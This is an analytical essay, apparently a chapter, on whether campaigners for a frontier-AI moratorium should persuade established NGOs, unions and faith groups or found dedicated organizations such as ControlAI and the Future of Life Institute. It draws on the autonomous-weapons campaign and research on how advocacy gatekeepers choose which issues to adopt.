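# Persuading Established NGOs or Founding Dedicated Organizations to Campaign on Frontier AI

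## The choice and the organizations involved

Since 2023, a growing number of people have asked governments to put a binding limit on the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Advocates with limited money and time can try to persuade existing charities, unions, churches and campaign groups to ask for such a limit, or they can help found organizations that work on little else. Advocates have tried both, often at once, and they disagree about which approach should get the next grant or hire.

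The demand became widely known through an open letter. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023) called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model from the American company OpenAI. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, including Elon Musk's, according to the newspaper Dawn. The signatories wanted governments to step in only if the laboratories refused. Later appeals have gone mostly to governments. In February 2026, however, more than 300 people marched between AI company offices in London to demand that chief executives support a pause; in November hundreds marched to the Prime Minister's office instead, according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026).

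### Frontier AI and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with those that developers are building to surpass them. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 and no longer is. A law on frontier AI therefore has to define a category whose members keep changing, and people define it differently. NDTV Profit's *'Unprecedented Risks'* defines it by ability, as the most advanced models, which can take on complex work in reasoning, coding, research and autonomous decision-making. The civil society groups that called for a moratorium in September 2026 defined it by danger, as models that "have the potential to cause severe or widespread harm to humans", as one signatory reported in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). A regulator could apply a test of ability before anyone had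 agreed on how dangerous a model was, but would need that agreement to apply a test of danger.

Superintelligence is AI that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In October 2025 the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton both signed a call to ban its development, according to Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* quotes the conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in".

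A ban on superintelligence would let companies keep selling and improving their models up to some limit, but a moratorium on frontier AI (which campaigners also call a "pause" or "freeze") would stop the next model until stated conditions are met.

### Dedicated organizations and established NGOs

A dedicated organization is a group whose main purpose is to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI. Five of them recur in the debate:

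- The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, is a well-funded think tank with staff in the United States and Europe.
- ControlAI began as a think tank and turned to lobbying legislators directly, starting with British ones.
- PauseAI organizes volunteers who protest, hand out leaflets and write to politicians in favour of a pause.
- The Center for AI Safety is a non-profit in San Francisco that combines research with public advocacy.
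- Encode is an organization of high-school and college students that works on AI legislation.

The descriptions of ControlAI, PauseAI and Encode are based on a survey of such groups that two organizers, Ben and Severin, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025. They considered most of the groups they listed to be in their early stages.

An established NGO is a non-governmental organization whose mandate, members or donors predate its interest in frontier AI. The term here also covers unions and faith bodies, although their members would rarely call them NGOs. Established NGOs include rights groups such as Media Rights Agenda, which defends press freedom in Nigeria. Disarmament groups have spent more than a decade seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons through the coalition Stop Killer Robots. Public Citizen is the consumer group most active on AI in the United States. Environmental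 groups such as Food & Water Watch and the Sunrise Movement took up AI more recently. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA have signed joint declarations on AI, as have faith bodies such as the Congress of Christian Leaders.

Some groups fit neither description well. Irreplaceable, a new American organization, resembles a dedicated group because it exists to win a freeze on AI. But its organizers appeal to people worried about jobs, climate and surveillance as much as to those who fear human extinction, and most of their partners are older progressive organizations.

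Many of these efforts have an issue entrepreneur behind them, a political science term for a person or small group that tries to get others to take up a new problem. Max Tegmark, the founder and chair of the Future of Life Institute, is one example. He helped coordinate the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which brought unions and faith groups together with AI researchers.

### From a signature to a standing programme

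An issue entrepreneur wants issue adoption from an established group, meaning that the group decides to campaign on the problem with its own name, staff and money. Groups can get involved to four degrees, and only the more demanding ones count as adoption.

Signing a statement requires the least from an organization. Someone in charge reads the text, agrees with it and adds the organization's name, and the organization need not do anything further. Media Rights Agenda signed the September 2026 call for a moratorium and also published the text on its website.

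Joining a coalition takes some continuing effort, since partners are expected to bring people. Irreplaceable's page for its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* of 20 October 2026 lists 18 partners. They include National Nurses United, Women's March, Public Citizen and Food & Water Watch, as well as newer groups such as Stop the AI Race and Humans in Control. A partner's contribution can range from a logo to hundreds of marchers, and a list of partners doesn't show how much each one contributes.

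In a funded project, a group sets aside money, often from an outside grant, and assigns people to a defined piece of work with an end date. A typical case would be a development charity that hires two people for eighteen months to brief diplomats. A petition that a group writes and promotes itself is similar, because it takes staff time even without a grant. WeMove Europe, which campaigns on a wide range of causes, ran one such petition, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), asking European Union institutions to lead efforts towards a temporary pause on dangerous AI systems. When the money or the campaign ends, the group can drop the subject without having to explain why to anyone.

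A standing programme has permanent staff and survives the end of any one grant or news story. Public Citizen has one on AI and employs a director of federal AI governance and technology policy, J.B. Branch, who comments on incidents involving advanced models. But a programme on AI may not focus on frontier AI. In the two weeks to 10 November 2025, Public Citizen demanded the withdrawal of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, launched a tracker of state bills on AI in health insurance, and urged the federal government to stop using the chatbot Grok. None of that would have limited the training of a more powerful model. A year later, though, it sued to stop five companies from developing new ones, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that they have had to divert resources from other planned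 work to deal with the companies' models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. If so, that is adoption in the full sense, though the plaintiffs also have a legal reason to say this, because they must show the court an injury.

The number of signatories that organizers usually publish overstates adoption, partly because the same names recur. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check 'Unprecedented Dangers'* reports that the organization had also signed a September 2025 call for international "red lines" on AI, which more than 70 organizations supported. Adding the totals of the two appeals therefore counts it twice. Some totals also combine organizations with individuals, and the headline of Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives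 no separate figure for either. Dedicated groups, which need no persuading, also add to the totals of appeals they helped to write. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), for example, include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI.

Signing also doesn't commit anyone to later conduct. Musk signed the 2023 letter and then set up his own AI laboratory, xAI. A more useful count would cover established groups that have a named employee, a budget and their own publications devoted to limiting frontier AI. That count would be much smaller and much harder to compile.

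### Frames and goal dilution

A frame is an account of what a problem is, who causes it and what should be done. The November 2026 lawsuit involves several frames. In Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*, Phil Aroneanu of the Irreplaceable Education Fund describes a loss of democratic control to a handful of billionaires. Brooke Istook of Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, describes chatbots that pushed children towards suicide. Matthew Platkin, the lawyer who filed the complaint, describes companies that knowingly release unsafe products, some of which could kill everyone.

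International bodies frame the issue in their own ways. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, asked states and companies to govern frontier models on the basis of international human rights law, according to AFP's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior public figures, place the urgent problems under peace and security, human rights and the rule of law, and the environment.

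How people frame AI's dangers affects which remedies they consider sufficient. A parent who sees AI mainly as a danger to children might be content with age limits, which would not slow the training of new models.

Goal dilution is the weakening or replacement of a campaign's original demand as the campaign adds partners, funders or new aims. The October walkout offers small examples. Its national organizers wanted a pause on new AI development until the public had more say, a share of the economic benefits and stronger safety protections, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*. Students at Florida A&M concentrated on surveillance. In Denver, an organizer asked for a freeze but spoke of a statewide moratorium and urged the crowd to keep data centres out of Colorado, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver,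 Golden, and Fort Collins*. The president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association gives his union's demands as "educators, not ed-tech" and "schools, not screens" in Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026).

A few quotations cannot establish how far the demand had shifted among the marchers, because local reporters choose which remarks to print. But the quotations do help distinguish dilution from framing, since the speakers at the walkout shared a slogan but asked for different things, while the plaintiffs in the lawsuit gave different reasons for requesting the same court order.

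### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- **22 March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause of at least six months.
- **May 2023.** The Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by industry leaders, that compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Elders cited it in a call for global co-operation.
- **22 October 2025.** The Future of Life Institute released the call for a ban on developing superintelligence.
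- **4 March 2026.** A coalition of unions, faith groups, conservatives and progressives announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration.
- **28 July 2026.** More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, should one become necessary, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
- **29 September 2026.** Civil society organizations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI.
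- **20 October 2026.** Protesters in more than 50 US cities demanded a moratorium on further AI development, according to a France 24 report relayed in UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*.
- **12 November 2026.** Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco.

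### Four positions and three disputed points

Advocates disagree about which organizations should campaign on frontier AI. Some would focus on persuading established organizations, which already have members, reputations and access to officials. Others would build dedicated organizations, because they think a group with many other causes will never put this one first. A third option is for dedicated organizations to fund and convene established ones, which then speak in their own names.

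The remaining position is that popular advocacy of either kind does harm. The researcher and writer Anton Leicht holds a version of it. He argues that a mass movement on AI safety would probably be captured by crude messages and would confuse the policy debate with unworkable proposals, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* People who share his worry tend to prefer what the article calls the "inside game": jobs in AI laboratories and government, and expert lobbying from think tanks.

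One of the three main points of disagreement is whom the public and lawmakers believe. A nurses' union can speak for its members but has no special knowledge of how companies train models. The Future of Life Institute has specialists, but critics in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss its work as "doomerism", as Dawn notes.

Speed and staying power are also in dispute. A few founders can start a new group quickly, but it can close if a few donors withdraw. Older organizations often decide slowly but last for decades. How much speed matters relative to staying power depends partly on how soon one expects superintelligence. An advocate who expects it within ten years cannot wait as long as the British abolitionists, whom one PauseAI organizer in the Transformer article takes as a model. They formed their committee in 1787 and won the ban on the slave trade in 1807.

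Finally, working with established partners reduces control of the message, because they bring their own ways of framing the issue and some will want a different demand. Felix de Simone, organizing director of PauseAI US, the separate American organization, says it accepts people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. That rule is easier to apply to individual volunteers than to a union with a board, a membership and its own list of demands.

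## The case for persuading established organizations

People who favour persuading established organizations argue first that it takes fewer resources than founding a new one. A new group has to recruit members, hire lawyers and get to know diplomats and reporters, and officials may still ignore it for years. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the big unions did that work long ago, for other reasons. An issue entrepreneur who wins one of them over, which mainly takes time, can put its members, lawyers, contacts and standing with officials behind the new issue.

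Supporters of persuading established organizations can also cite research on how campaigns spread, which suggests that a few central organizations decide whether the rest take an issue seriously. Their best example is the campaign against autonomous weapons, which grew very quickly once a well-known group took it up but had still not won a treaty after more than a decade of talks.

### What an established group already has

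Experience of treaty-making is probably the hardest of these assets to build from nothing. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, covers the movement to limit weapons because of the suffering they cause. It credits the movement with bans on antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and with a treaty regulating the arms trade. Most of the 14 campaigners the clinic interviewed work on several weapons issues. Someone who has followed one treaty through its negotiations knows which diplomats draft the text and how a few states can stall it.

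Established organizations tend to keep their diplomatic access. A photograph from Human Rights Watch (2026) shows Bonnie Docherty delivering a statement to the governments' expert group on autonomous weapons on 1 September 2026, almost fourteen years after the organization first called for a ban on them. Established organizations also benefit from having legal staff. Human Rights Watch wrote its first report on these weapons with the same Harvard clinic, and few groups could arrange such a partnership in their first year. Unions bring members who already pay dues and come to meetings. National Nurses United, a partner in the October 2026 walkout, already had nurses as members.

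Press contacts are a weaker part of the case, because a dedicated organization can evidently get its founder into a wire story too. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News when the latest round of weapons talks ended in November 2026, quoted both Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of established groups.

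The other assets have also lost some value. Campaigners told the Harvard clinic that US visas had become harder to get and passes to important meetings scarcer. Funding for humanitarian organizations worldwide fell by more than 30 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to the same guide. An organization that has just lost staff may have nobody to work on a new subject, even if the argument for taking it up is good.

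### How a gatekeeper passes an issue on

The political scientists Clifford Bob and Charli Carpenter have studied how causes find backers. Bob wrote about rebels and minorities who looked for support abroad, and Carpenter about why networks of campaign groups take up some problems and not others. Neither believes that NGOs simply respond to the worst suffering.

An entrepreneur first has to make a pitch, and Bob (2010) describes how hard that is in *Power, Exchange, and Marketing*, a chapter of his book *The Marketing of Rebellion*. Movements seeking support must persuade distant people who have little at stake and limited attention and money, and many other worthy movements want their help too. The SSRC's notice of the book summarizes Bob's conclusion as "support goes to the savviest, not the neediest". His two cases are the Zapatista rebels in Mexico and the Ogoni, an ethnic group in Nigeria's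 oil region. Ogoni leaders at first asked for autonomy for a neglected minority and won little support abroad. They did much better when they talked about an oil company's pollution, which environmental groups already knew how to campaign on.

The organization then vets the pitch. Its staff can take on only a few of the many possible causes. They ask whether a cause is just and what it would do for their organization. Biswas (2005), reviewing Bob's book, places it among studies that find that strategic and material interests influence NGOs, and adds that such studies don't deny the groups' principles.

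Gatekeepers are organizations so central to a network of advocacy groups that their decision to adopt or refuse an issue sways the rest. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter argues that this power comes from an organization's position in the network rather than from qualities of the organization itself. On that view, an entrepreneur would do better to approach a smaller charity that everybody works with than a rich one with few ties to other groups.

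If a gatekeeper organization adopts an issue, other groups treat it as legitimate. They can't investigate every proposal, so a larger group's decision saves them work and makes it more likely that they will have partners. As they join, the coalition grows and becomes harder for governments to ignore. Carpenter lists child soldiers, conflict diamonds and landmines as issues that reached the global agenda only after a mainstream organization had adopted them, no matter how long others had been raising them.

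If the gatekeeper refuses, usually nothing happens, which makes refusals hard to study. Carpenter (2011) dealt with this by comparing weapons. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, she observes that campaigns since the early 1990s had led to bans on some weapons while at least as many equivalent ones had escaped attention. According to the abstract in Duck of Minerva's *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks*, she compared landmines and blinding lasers, which had norms against them, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which did not. She attributes the difference largely to choices made inside the best-connected organizations. Four weapons are a small sample, and they differ in other ways that could matter, such as how well doctors can document the injuries.

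### What gatekeepers look for

Carpenter, Duygulu, Montgomery and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, asked the people who make these decisions. They ran a series of focus groups with practitioners in human security, the field that deals with threats to people's lives and safety as opposed to threats to states. The participants explained how central organizations choose issues, and they also judged specific candidate issues. They named five sets of factors:

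- the attributes of the entrepreneur, such as credentials and skill
- the attributes of the organization that might adopt the issue, such as its mandate and budget
- the wider political context
- the attributes of the issue itself
- relations within the network, meaning how the issue and its backers are connected to other issues and other groups

When the participants discussed particular candidate issues, they cited relations within the network and the attributes of the issue much more consistently than anything else. Their emphasis on network relations seems more believable because people asked about their own decisions may give flattering reasons, and "it would annoy our partners" is not a flattering reason for turning down a cause.

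According to E-International Relations' review of Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes* (2014), an attractive issue has an obviously vulnerable victim, an obviously guilty perpetrator, a clear problem with a credible solution, and some emotional appeal. It should also differ from what the network already does, but not by too much.

The book follows three campaigns. One opposed autonomous weapons, and another, by the group CIVIC, sought amends for civilians harmed in war. The third, against infant male circumcision, failed on nearly all of these counts. Its backers called circumcision a human rights violation, but Amnesty International found it difficult to adopt the issue without medical proof of harm. The apparent perpetrators were parents, the World Health Organization was promoting circumcision to reduce the spread of HIV, and many campaigners thought female genital mutilation was a much more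 serious problem.

An entrepreneur can change some of these things by describing the victim and the remedy differently, or by approaching another organization first, but even a skilled pitch can't resolve a conflict with a major health agency's policy. The reviewer also points out two gaps in the book. It doesn't examine the private interests of the people who make the decisions, and it gives no examples of the sudden events that it says sometimes push an unpromising issue onto the agenda.

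### Autonomous weapons from 2004 to 2013

An autonomous weapon, or "killer robot", finds and attacks targets without a human operator, unlike a drone that a pilot steers from a distance. Academics began asking for a norm against such weapons in 2004. In 2009 several of them founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scientists and philosophers. (Carpenter's article in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* dates the committee's own warnings to 2004, which must refer to the people who later formed it.)

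For a long time, campaigners against autonomous weapons could not get established NGOs to take up the issue. When Carpenter asked senior staff at disarmament organizations about it in 2009, many were bemused. They told her that civilians in war faced far more serious threats and that nobody had yet built or used these weapons. One said, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." ICRAC proposed a norm at a meeting in Berlin in 2010, but in the spring of 2011 still no NGO had autonomous weapons formally on its agenda.

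The first sign of change came from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special standing in the laws of war. Its president, Jakob Kellenberger, raised the ethical problems of autonomous weapons in a September 2011 speech. In April 2012 Article 36, a small British group that works on weapons, became the first NGO to suggest an outright ban. In *Networks in Arms*, Carpenter considered Article 36 well placed to start campaigns on neglected weapons because it had positioned itself between single-weapon networks and the wider human security network.

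Eight years of warnings had drawn almost no response from NGOs before Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban, in November 2012. Within a month, nine well-known organizations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. Thirty NGOs attended a conference in London in April 2013, just before the campaign's public launch, and 29 had formally signed up by mid-May, six months after the report.

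Carpenter wrote about the report on Duck of Minerva the day it came out. She expected Human Rights Watch to bring visibility and legitimacy to a fringe issue, and she thought that how it took up the issue mattered too. A press release takes little effort, whereas a full report signals that an organization has committed thought and resources and intends to lead. Similarly, signing a call for a moratorium on frontier AI signals less commitment than hiring someone to work on the issue.

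Human Rights Watch, a large general organization, set off the spread, but it did not do so alone. By the time it published, specialists had spent years working out the arguments, ICRAC had made a proposal, and Article 36 had already called for the ban. The order of publication doesn't prove that Human Rights Watch relied on this work, but Human Rights Watch had far less to invent than the first academics did. ICRAC, a small specialist group, dealt only with military robots, which made it a counterpart of today's dedicated organizations.

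A reader of Carpenter's blog suggested other explanations for the timing, namely that drone strikes had made the public more aware of military robots and that campaigners had free time after winning the treaty against cluster munitions. Carpenter replied that many such factors matter, but that they often work through the connections people make between issues. The two accounts are compatible, since drones and spare staff could explain why Human Rights Watch acted when it did, while its central position explains why so many others followed.

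The later history of autonomous weapons also supports Carpenter's account. Her 2011 article used them as an example of a neglected issue. She had also singled out the presence or absence of Human Rights Watch and the ICRC as the most important factor in whether a weapons campaign becomes prominent. Both then took up the issue, and it became prominent. A single case is modest evidence, but it is better than an explanation made up after the outcome was known.

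The Future of Life Institute did not exist when the campaign began, but joined later. In July 2015 it published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The letter gave the campaign technical authority that humanitarian groups could not easily supply. The institute was still commenting on the talks in November 2026, when Tegmark complained that states had settled for discussing the problem "for the 14th year".

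### What the talks had achieved by late 2026

The diplomatic record is much less encouraging than the coalition's growth. Most of the talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

- **2013.** The members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.
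- **December 2021.** A review conference failed to agree on new rules, notably because Russia and the United States objected, as Amnesty International UK reported. Stop Killer Robots had grown to about 180 NGOs by then, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.
- **November 2023.** In the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, 164 states supported the first resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023).
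- **December 2025.** The General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to ask the convention's members to complete their discussions "with a view to future negotiations".
- **September 2026.** The governments' expert group adopted its final report by consensus, as its chair recorded in a United Nations transcript. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreed text, which defines the weapons, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.
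- **October 2026.** A committee of the General Assembly approved a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument, with 163 states in favour.
- **21 November 2026.** The next review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

Campaigners had wanted much more from that last meeting. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had asked states to support negotiating a new protocol to the convention, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should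 be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty remained possible, while the ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

The General Assembly votes also make the campaign look slightly more successful than it has been. Support was 164 states in 2023 and 163 three years later, although the wording became stronger in between. Voting for a resolution is also easier than pressing for a treaty. Around 100 countries backed legally binding rules within a short timeframe at the November conference, despite opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

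Adoption therefore quickly had the effect Carpenter predicted. In a 2015 post on Duck of Minerva, she credited the network of disarmament NGOs with getting the issue onto the UN agenda at all. Governments had agreed to hold talks within about a year of the Human Rights Watch report. But thirteen years of talks have produced no binding rule, and activists say that armed drones that can strike on their own have already been used in a few conflicts.

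It is hard to blame this outcome on the choice to work through established organizations. A dedicated organization would have met the same Russian objections, and nobody has shown that it would have handled them better. But the record does suggest that getting an established organization to adopt the cause is not most of the job. An advocate who persuades Human Rights Watch to demand a halt to frontier AI gains an ally and a place on the agenda, but still has to overcome opposition from governments that want the technology.

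### How far the example carries over to frontier AI

The precedent for acting early carries over best to frontier AI. Disarmament groups began campaigning to ban autonomous weapons when these hardly existed, a few years after some of the groups' own staff had dismissed the subject. An entrepreneur who is told that superintelligence is science fiction can reply that respected organizations once said the same about autonomous weapons and changed their minds.

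Only part of the existing network carries over to frontier AI. In 2012 the key groups had already worked together on landmines and cluster munitions, and they knew who would lead. The organizations interested in frontier AI include nurses' and teachers' groups, press freedom groups, environmental groups and churches, and many of them have never worked together. It is unclear which of them could be a gatekeeper for all the others. A union's decision may sway other unions but not rights groups, in which case advocates would have to win over several central organizations, one network at a time.

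The familiar ban model also fits frontier AI less well than it fits autonomous weapons. Campaigners could present autonomous weapons as the next item after landmines and cluster munitions, with the same kind of victim and treaty. Frontier AI is a set of general-purpose products that many members of these organizations use at work. Its worst predicted harms would fall on everyone, so campaigners have no particular victim to photograph. They can easily name those responsible, however, because only a few companies build such models.

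The model has suffered setbacks since 2012. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing national security, and Lithuania also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions. A government worried about falling behind a rival in AI could make the same argument.

Perhaps the most serious difference is in what a partial treaty could do. When the big military powers blocked progress on landmines, willing states went ahead without them. According to the Harvard clinic, 94 member states have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, so the treaty achieved a great deal even though the United States and Russia never joined. Some observers now suggest a similar route for autonomous weapons.

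A treaty that the United States stayed out of would work less well for frontier AI. The five companies named in the November 2026 lawsuit are all American, and such a treaty would not stop them from training anything unless its members controlled chips or markets that the companies could not do without. For the same reason, a skill that made disarmament NGOs effective, building majorities among small and middle-sized states, may be worth less here than a union's ability to pressure members of Congress.

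### Refusal and reshaping

Sceptics of this approach say that established groups may reject the issue, or may accept it and change it into something else. Both happened with autonomous weapons. Established groups turned advocates away for years, and a similar delay might be too long for people who expect superintelligence soon. Earlier critics had argued that robots would make war more likely, or that people have a right not to be killed on a machine's decision. *Losing Humanity*, a Human Rights Watch report, narrowed the case to the protection of civilians, the argument most likely to persuade military officers and specialists in humanitarian law.

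One reader of Carpenter's blog, whom she addresses as Mark, thought this was a mistake. He wrote that the laws of war forbid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage, so a good enough robot might comply. He objected that the report made unsupported claims about what machines could never do, and predicted that the approach would lead to codes of ethics and cautious deployment instead of a global convention. Fourteen years later there was indeed no convention, but this was mainly because a few military powers opposed one, and a different moral argument probably wouldn't have persuaded them.

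Carpenter replied that campaigners pick the part of the argument most likely to persuade a given audience, and that Human Rights Watch's mandate requires it to refer to human rights and humanitarian law. She expected other members of the coalition to bring in their own concerns.

Defenders of persuading established organizations argue that whether an organization refuses an issue or reshapes it depends on the pitch, and that an entrepreneur can reduce both risks by studying the organization's mandate first. The argument has some merit. Disarmament groups dismissed autonomous weapons as science fiction but took up the issue when it was presented as a threat to civilians. Similarly, foreign environmentalists took an interest in the Ogoni once they heard about the oil.

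A pitch that makes an organization less likely to refuse can also make it more likely to reshape the demand, since a group that joins for its own reasons may settle for its own remedy. The entrepreneur could accept a new reason for the demand without changing the demand itself. This worked in 2012, when Human Rights Watch changed the argument but still asked for a ban. The civil liberties and press freedom groups that signed the September 2026 call for a moratorium on frontier AI have so far accepted similar terms, though signing required little of them.

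## The case for founding dedicated organizations

For people who would rather found new organizations, the campaign against autonomous weapons shows that a cause respectable groups consider science fiction needs somebody whose job doesn't depend on those groups' approval. Human Rights Watch needed eight years to take up the issue, and for much of that time a few academics with their own committee kept it alive.

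Supporters of dedicated organizations say that a group with one purpose can make an unpopular demand early, because it has no other causes that the demand might harm. Its director can start a campaign without first persuading colleagues who run programmes on refugees or pensions. Staff who work only on frontier AI become experts, and they have no other subject to move on to when newspapers lose interest.

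Decent evidence suggests that dedicated organizations can start early. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that when ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Dedicated organizations can also hold to a hard demand. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development, which many campaigners would have counted as a victory. Within days, ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a slowdown would be useless against the extinction threat, and asked for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

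The staying power of dedicated organizations is harder to judge. Public attention to AI has mostly grown since 2023, so the newer groups haven't yet had to last through a decade of low interest. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, has at least survived some years when the subject drew little attention.

### CIVIC and the civilians nobody had to compensate

CIVIC, the group behind one of the three campaigns in Charli Carpenter's book, is a useful precedent because its founder filled a gap that established groups had left. The laws of war forbid armies to target civilians or to harm them out of proportion to the military gain, but they don't require an army to compensate a family whose relatives it kills in a lawful attack. Human rights organizations mostly investigate violations, so these families fell outside their usual work.

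Marla Ruzicka, a young American activist, went to Afghanistan after the 2001 invasion, and later to Iraq, to record what civilian families had lost. She founded the Campaign for Innocent Victims in Conflict in 2003. With Senator Patrick Leahy's help, she got Congress to set aside money for civilians whom American operations had harmed. A car bomb killed her in Baghdad in April 2005, but the organization continued its work and later became the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

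Ruzicka succeeded quickly with a request that one government could grant from its budget, and the American military had its own reasons to want goodwill among Afghans and Iraqis. CIVIC never won a general legal duty to make amends, which would have constrained every army. A ban on superintelligence is more like that duty than like a relief fund.

### New groups in empty and crowded fields

A new group's chance of survival depends partly on how many similar groups already exist. Density, the number of organizations in a field, is the main variable in organizational ecology, a branch of sociology that studies populations of organizations. At low density, each additional group makes the work more familiar to donors, officials and recruits, which encourages people to found more groups and helps the existing ones survive. Past some point, the groups mostly compete for the same grants and staff,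 and the founding rate falls as density rises.

In 2019, the political scientists Sarah Bush and Jennifer Hadden applied this idea to international NGOs based in the United States, arguing that crowding helped explain why people were founding fewer of them. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who studies advocacy groups that work across borders, adds that competition encourages specialization. A new organization does better by taking up a tactic or problem that the big generalists leave alone than by copying their programme on a smaller scale.

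If this research carries over to frontier AI, 2023 was a good time to found a group, and founding one now is harder to justify unless it does something new. The existing groups have already divided up much of the work. Another group like ControlAI in Westminster would presumably add less than the first did, whereas a group in a capital where nobody briefs legislators might add a lot. However, crowding matters because groups compete for money, and when a few donors provide most of it, the field's growth may depend more on their opinions than on how many groups already exist.

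### The Future of Life Institute

The institute has far more money than the other two. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* show that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. It spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, $5.0 million on payroll, and $4.4 million on legal and professional fees.

The Future of Life Institute is best known for its open letters, which make a short demand, carry the signatures of famous people and invite the public to sign too. It published letters on autonomous weapons in 2015, a six-month pause in AI training in 2023 and superintelligence in 2025. An open letter can make a demand known around the world in a day, and people who would never work together can sign it. But it isn't binding, and no leading laboratory stopped training for six months in 2023.

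The institute also lobbies, on a smaller scale. Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*, which draws on official disclosures, puts its total US lobbying filings at about $450,000 through March 2026 and names the law firm Dentons as its lobbyist. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* reports that the institute declared €446,619 of advocacy spending in the European Union for 2024 and six lobbyists, equivalent to 3.25 full-time staff. It also reports 29 employees for the whole institute in 2025. Longterm Wiki is partly machine-generated, so its figures need caution.

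In 2025, the institute received 99 percent of its income from one donor. Its accounts list $45.2 million in grants from the Lightcone Foundation, a related organization whose board includes the institute's executive director. The institute did no fundraising and ended the year with net assets of $4.3 million, a little over a month's spending. Because it has no members to consult and very few donors to satisfy, it has the freedom that supporters of dedicated organizations value.

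It also makes the institute depend on one decision each year, though the overlap between the boards probably makes a sudden break less likely. The reserves behind the institute may also be large. Longterm Wiki lists a 2021 donation of $665.8 million from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, which would cover about fourteen years at the 2025 rate if the related foundations still hold most of it.

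### ControlAI

ControlAI's method is to ask every relevant official for a meeting, explain the extinction risk, propose a policy and request a public commitment. In Britain its staff write to parliamentarians without an introduction, brief those who agree to meet, and ask them to sign a campaign statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly and act in Parliament. ControlAI lists the signatories and their offices on its website. They include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

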